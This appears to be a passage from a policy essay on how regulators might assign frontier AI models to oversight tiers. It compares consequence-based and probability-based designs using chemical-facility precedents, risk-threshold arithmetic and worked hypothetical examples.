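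GAO objected that the Department's own rule required it to consider all three elements. It also criticised the Department for counting human casualties but not economic damage when assessing consequence.

The Department overhauled its method between 2013 and 2016, working with Sandia National Laboratories on a model of economic losses and revising how it scored threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Security* describes the overhaul as a move away from predominantly consequence-based assessments. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented.

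The new method moved a lot of sites. The figures in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) imply that the Department reassessed about 2,776 sites that already had a tier:

| Result for sites that already had a tier | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same tier | 1,001 | 36% |
| Different tier | 1,345 | 48% |
| No longer in any tier | 430 | 15% |

Another 889 sites that had previously been outside the tiers moved into one.

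The Department gave four main reasons for these changes. Three were improvements in estimating consequences, such as better data on where people lived around a site, and the fourth was that sites had changed the chemicals they held. None concerned threat or vulnerability, so the Department did not attribute the changes to the addition of probability. GAO doesn't say how many sites moved for each reason, so probability may have had some effect, but most of the explained improvement came from measuring harm better.

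The programme also shows that self-reported consequences can be wrong. In 2015 GAO recalculated, for a sample of sites, the distance within which a toxic cloud could seriously injure people. It estimated that about 4,200 of some 36,800 sites had misreported this distance. The Department fixed this by collecting the underlying data and calculating the distance itself. It could do so because the distance depends on the chemical, the amount and the conditions of its release, not on the owner's judgement of the site's security.

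None of this shows whether the new tiers made anyone safer. In 2018 GAO found that the Department wasn't measuring how much its inspections reduced the sites' vulnerability. The programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023, and high-risk sites now have to manage their own security risks, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*.

### When the worst case is extinction

Some researchers think a frontier model could contribute to human extinction. If a regulator assumes this failure when classifying models, every frontier model goes into the top tier, and the tiers no longer distinguish between them. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary risk assessment, where even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity look infinite.

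Including probability doesn't solve the problem of classifying systems that could cause human extinction. If a regulator treats extinction as an infinite loss, multiplying it by any chance above zero still gives an infinite loss. If the regulator counts eight billion deaths instead, a one-in-a-million chance gives 8,000 expected deaths and a 1-in-100 chance gives 80 million. The tier would then depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

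Feakins and colleagues suggest applying a British principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer would keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth, and could then release the model. The principle sets a stopping point but doesn't assign a tier. It also works only if the possible loss is finite, because even a slight reduction in the chance of an infinite loss would justify any cost.

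A crowded top tier might be tolerable. American agencies have thousands of dams in their top class and use risk estimates to choose which ones to repair. Far fewer companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could examine each company. The regulator would still use the tier to decide which companies to examine, even if it couldn't use the tier to rank them.

### Realistic scenarios and misplaced effort

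A regulator could exclude extinction from its classification by considering only realistic failures, but deciding which failures are realistic requires a judgement about probability. The rules for dams and nuclear facilities depend on similar judgements.

Probability still plays a much smaller role here than in a risk-based tier. The regulator would decide once, in public, which scenarios count, and then apply the list to every model. It wouldn't need to know whether the chance of theft at a particular company was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. But the decision could matter a great deal for a borderline scenario, as theft was for the strict and lenient classifiers.

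Focusing on worst cases can also distort priorities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. Suppose that each year one model has a 1-in-10-million chance of helping to cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and another has a 1-in-20 chance of helping an attack that shuts down hospitals and kills 200. The expected deaths are 0.01 a year from the epidemic and 10 a year from the hospital attack. A regulator that spent its whole budget on the epidemic would be ignoring a danger with a thousand times as many expected deaths.

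Koessler and colleagues make a related criticism of company frameworks. Companies seem to ask mainly whether an ability could lead to disaster, which can make their thresholds too strict if criminals have no access to the model or society has good defences. Without risk estimates, a company may also unknowingly accept much more danger from one ability than from another.

As with dams, these are better reasons to use probability when deciding what to fix first than when deciding whom to oversee.

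### Whether benefits should count

Consequence-based tiers also leave out benefits. A model that helps researchers design vaccines would be in the same tier as a less useful model that could do equal damage. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find that government agencies in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its potential harm when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

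But a tier doesn't have to determine whether a company may release its model. A regulator could examine the vaccine model as closely as the other one and still be more willing to approve it. If the examination would delay useful research, the regulator should probably start it sooner rather than make it less thorough.

Benefits would also be hard to put into a formula. Maritime regulators used aviation to calculate how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, and they measured aviation's benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may miss much of what AI contributes, such as basic scientific discoveries.

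### Risk thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a government might say that a model must not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they address harm directly, whereas compute and capabilities are only proxies for it. With risk thresholds, a regulator can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and can set the limit before a company has an estimate to defend. But Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates too unreliable to decide whether a company may go ahead. They recommend using compute to choose which models to examine and capability thresholds to trigger safeguards. Risk thresholds would help set the capability thresholds, alongside other considerations such as expert judgement.

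An invented example shows how this could work:

1. A government decides to accept at most 10 extra deaths a year, on average, from biological attacks that a model assists.
2. Analysts estimate that people attempt two such attacks a year and that a successful one would kill 10,000.
3. The model can therefore raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 10 ÷ (2 × 10,000) = 0.0005.
4. If 2 in 1,000 attempts would succeed without the model, the capability threshold is the amount of help that raises this to 2.5 in 1,000.

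Under the threshold, a model can make success up to 1.25 times as likely. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory gave a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times for a typical task, so even a trial of that size couldn't show which side of the threshold a model was on.

The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. If people attempt an attack only once every 50 years, the same limit on deaths would allow the model to raise the chance of success by five percentage points, from 0.2% to 5.2%. Uncertainty about probability therefore makes the capability threshold uncertain too. The advantage is that a government would set the threshold once for all models, with access to intelligence that companies don't have, and outsiders could see which assumptions mattered.

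Choosing the acceptable level of risk is also hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The highest acceptable probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

Since 2024, practice has stayed close to Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to rely mainly on capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 thresholds are based on capability, and even the Oxford memo, which recommends tiers based on expected harm, uses capabilities when nobody can estimate that harm. Murray and colleagues don't recommend basing decisions on the exact numbers from their cyberattack models. Feakins and colleagues report that the vast majority of analyses in safety cases about AI misalignment are still qualitative. (A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)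 Methods have improved, but risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough for the larger role that Koessler and colleagues hoped they would eventually have.

### Three designs compared

Four hypothetical models can illustrate the effect of leaving probability out of the tiers. Two of them, the guarded model and the exposed model, have the same abilities, but the exposed model's developer has weak security.

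| Model | Damage if it fails | Estimated chance per year | Damage times chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | $200 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $2 million a year |
| Exposed model | $200 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $200 million a year |
| Office assistant | $500 million | 1 in 10 | $50 million a year |
| Translation app | $1 million | 1 in 2 | $500,000 a year |

Suppose the consequence-based tiers start at $100 million of damage for the middle tier and $1 billion for the top, and the risk-based tiers start at $10 million and $100 million of expected damage a year. A combined design uses consequence to assign the tier and risk to decide the order in which the regulator deals with problems.

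| Model | Consequence only | Risk only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Top | Bottom | Top tier, third priority |
| Exposed model | Top | Top | Top tier, first priority |
| Office assistant | Middle | Middle | Middle tier, second priority |
| Translation app | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom tier, last priority |

The consequence-only design gives the regulator no reason to visit the exposed model before the guarded one. But if a visit halves the chance of failure, it saves an average of $100 million a year at the exposed model and only $1 million at the guarded one.

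The risk-only design gets this right but puts the guarded model in the same tier as a translation app. Its tiers also depend on the estimated chances being roughly correct. The next table shows where each model would belong if its real chance of failure were 100 times higher or lower than the estimate. (The chance can't exceed 100%, which limits the increase for the office assistant and the translation app.)

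| Model | Risk tier from the estimate | Correct tier if the chance is 100 times higher | Correct tier if it is 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Bottom | Top | Bottom |
| Exposed model | Top | Top | Bottom |
| Office assistant | Middle | Top | Bottom |
| Translation app | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom |

The most dangerous mistake is underestimating the guarded model's chance of failure. If its developer's estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the model is as dangerous as the exposed one but gets the least oversight. Overestimating the exposed model's chance of failure is less serious, because it only subjects the developer to unnecessary checks.

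An error of this size is quite possible. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument for the guarded model's security is flawed, and that if it is, the model has a 1-in-10 chance of failing each year. The formula from Ord and colleagues then gives an overall annual chance of failure of about 1 in 1,000, 100 times the developer's estimate.

Under the combined design, the same error puts the guarded model third in line when it should be tied for first, so its developer may wait too long to fix a weakness. But the developer still has all the top tier's basic duties, which might include outside testing, security audits and incident reports, so examiners could notice the mistake.

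Probability could also affect duties in this design, as long as it only adds to the basic ones. The regulator might give the exposed model's developer six months to improve its security and require nothing extra of the guarded model's developer. This would reward safer design without changing either model's tier. Developers would still have a reason to underestimate their risks, but would gain less from it, because a low estimate could spare them the extra work but not the audits.

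Errors in the damage estimates could still put a system in the wrong tier. If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100, the office assistant might belong in any of the three tiers under either consequence-based design. The guarded and exposed models would stay in the top tier, because even $2 billion in damage is above the cutoff. Risk-only tiers are vulnerable to errors in both probability and consequence.

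The best argument against the combined design is its cost to careful developers. Suppose the basic duties cost the guarded model's developer $5 million a year and halve the chance of failure. If the estimate is right, they prevent an average of only $1 million of damage a year, so they aren't worth the money. If the estimate is 100 times too low, they prevent $100 million. The duties break even when the chance of such an error is about 4%:

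(0.96 × $1 million) + (0.04 × $100 million) ≈ $5 million

A regulator that was more than 96% sure of the developer's estimate could therefore justify lighter duties. It is hard to see how a regulator could be that sure about a new kind of system with few past failures.
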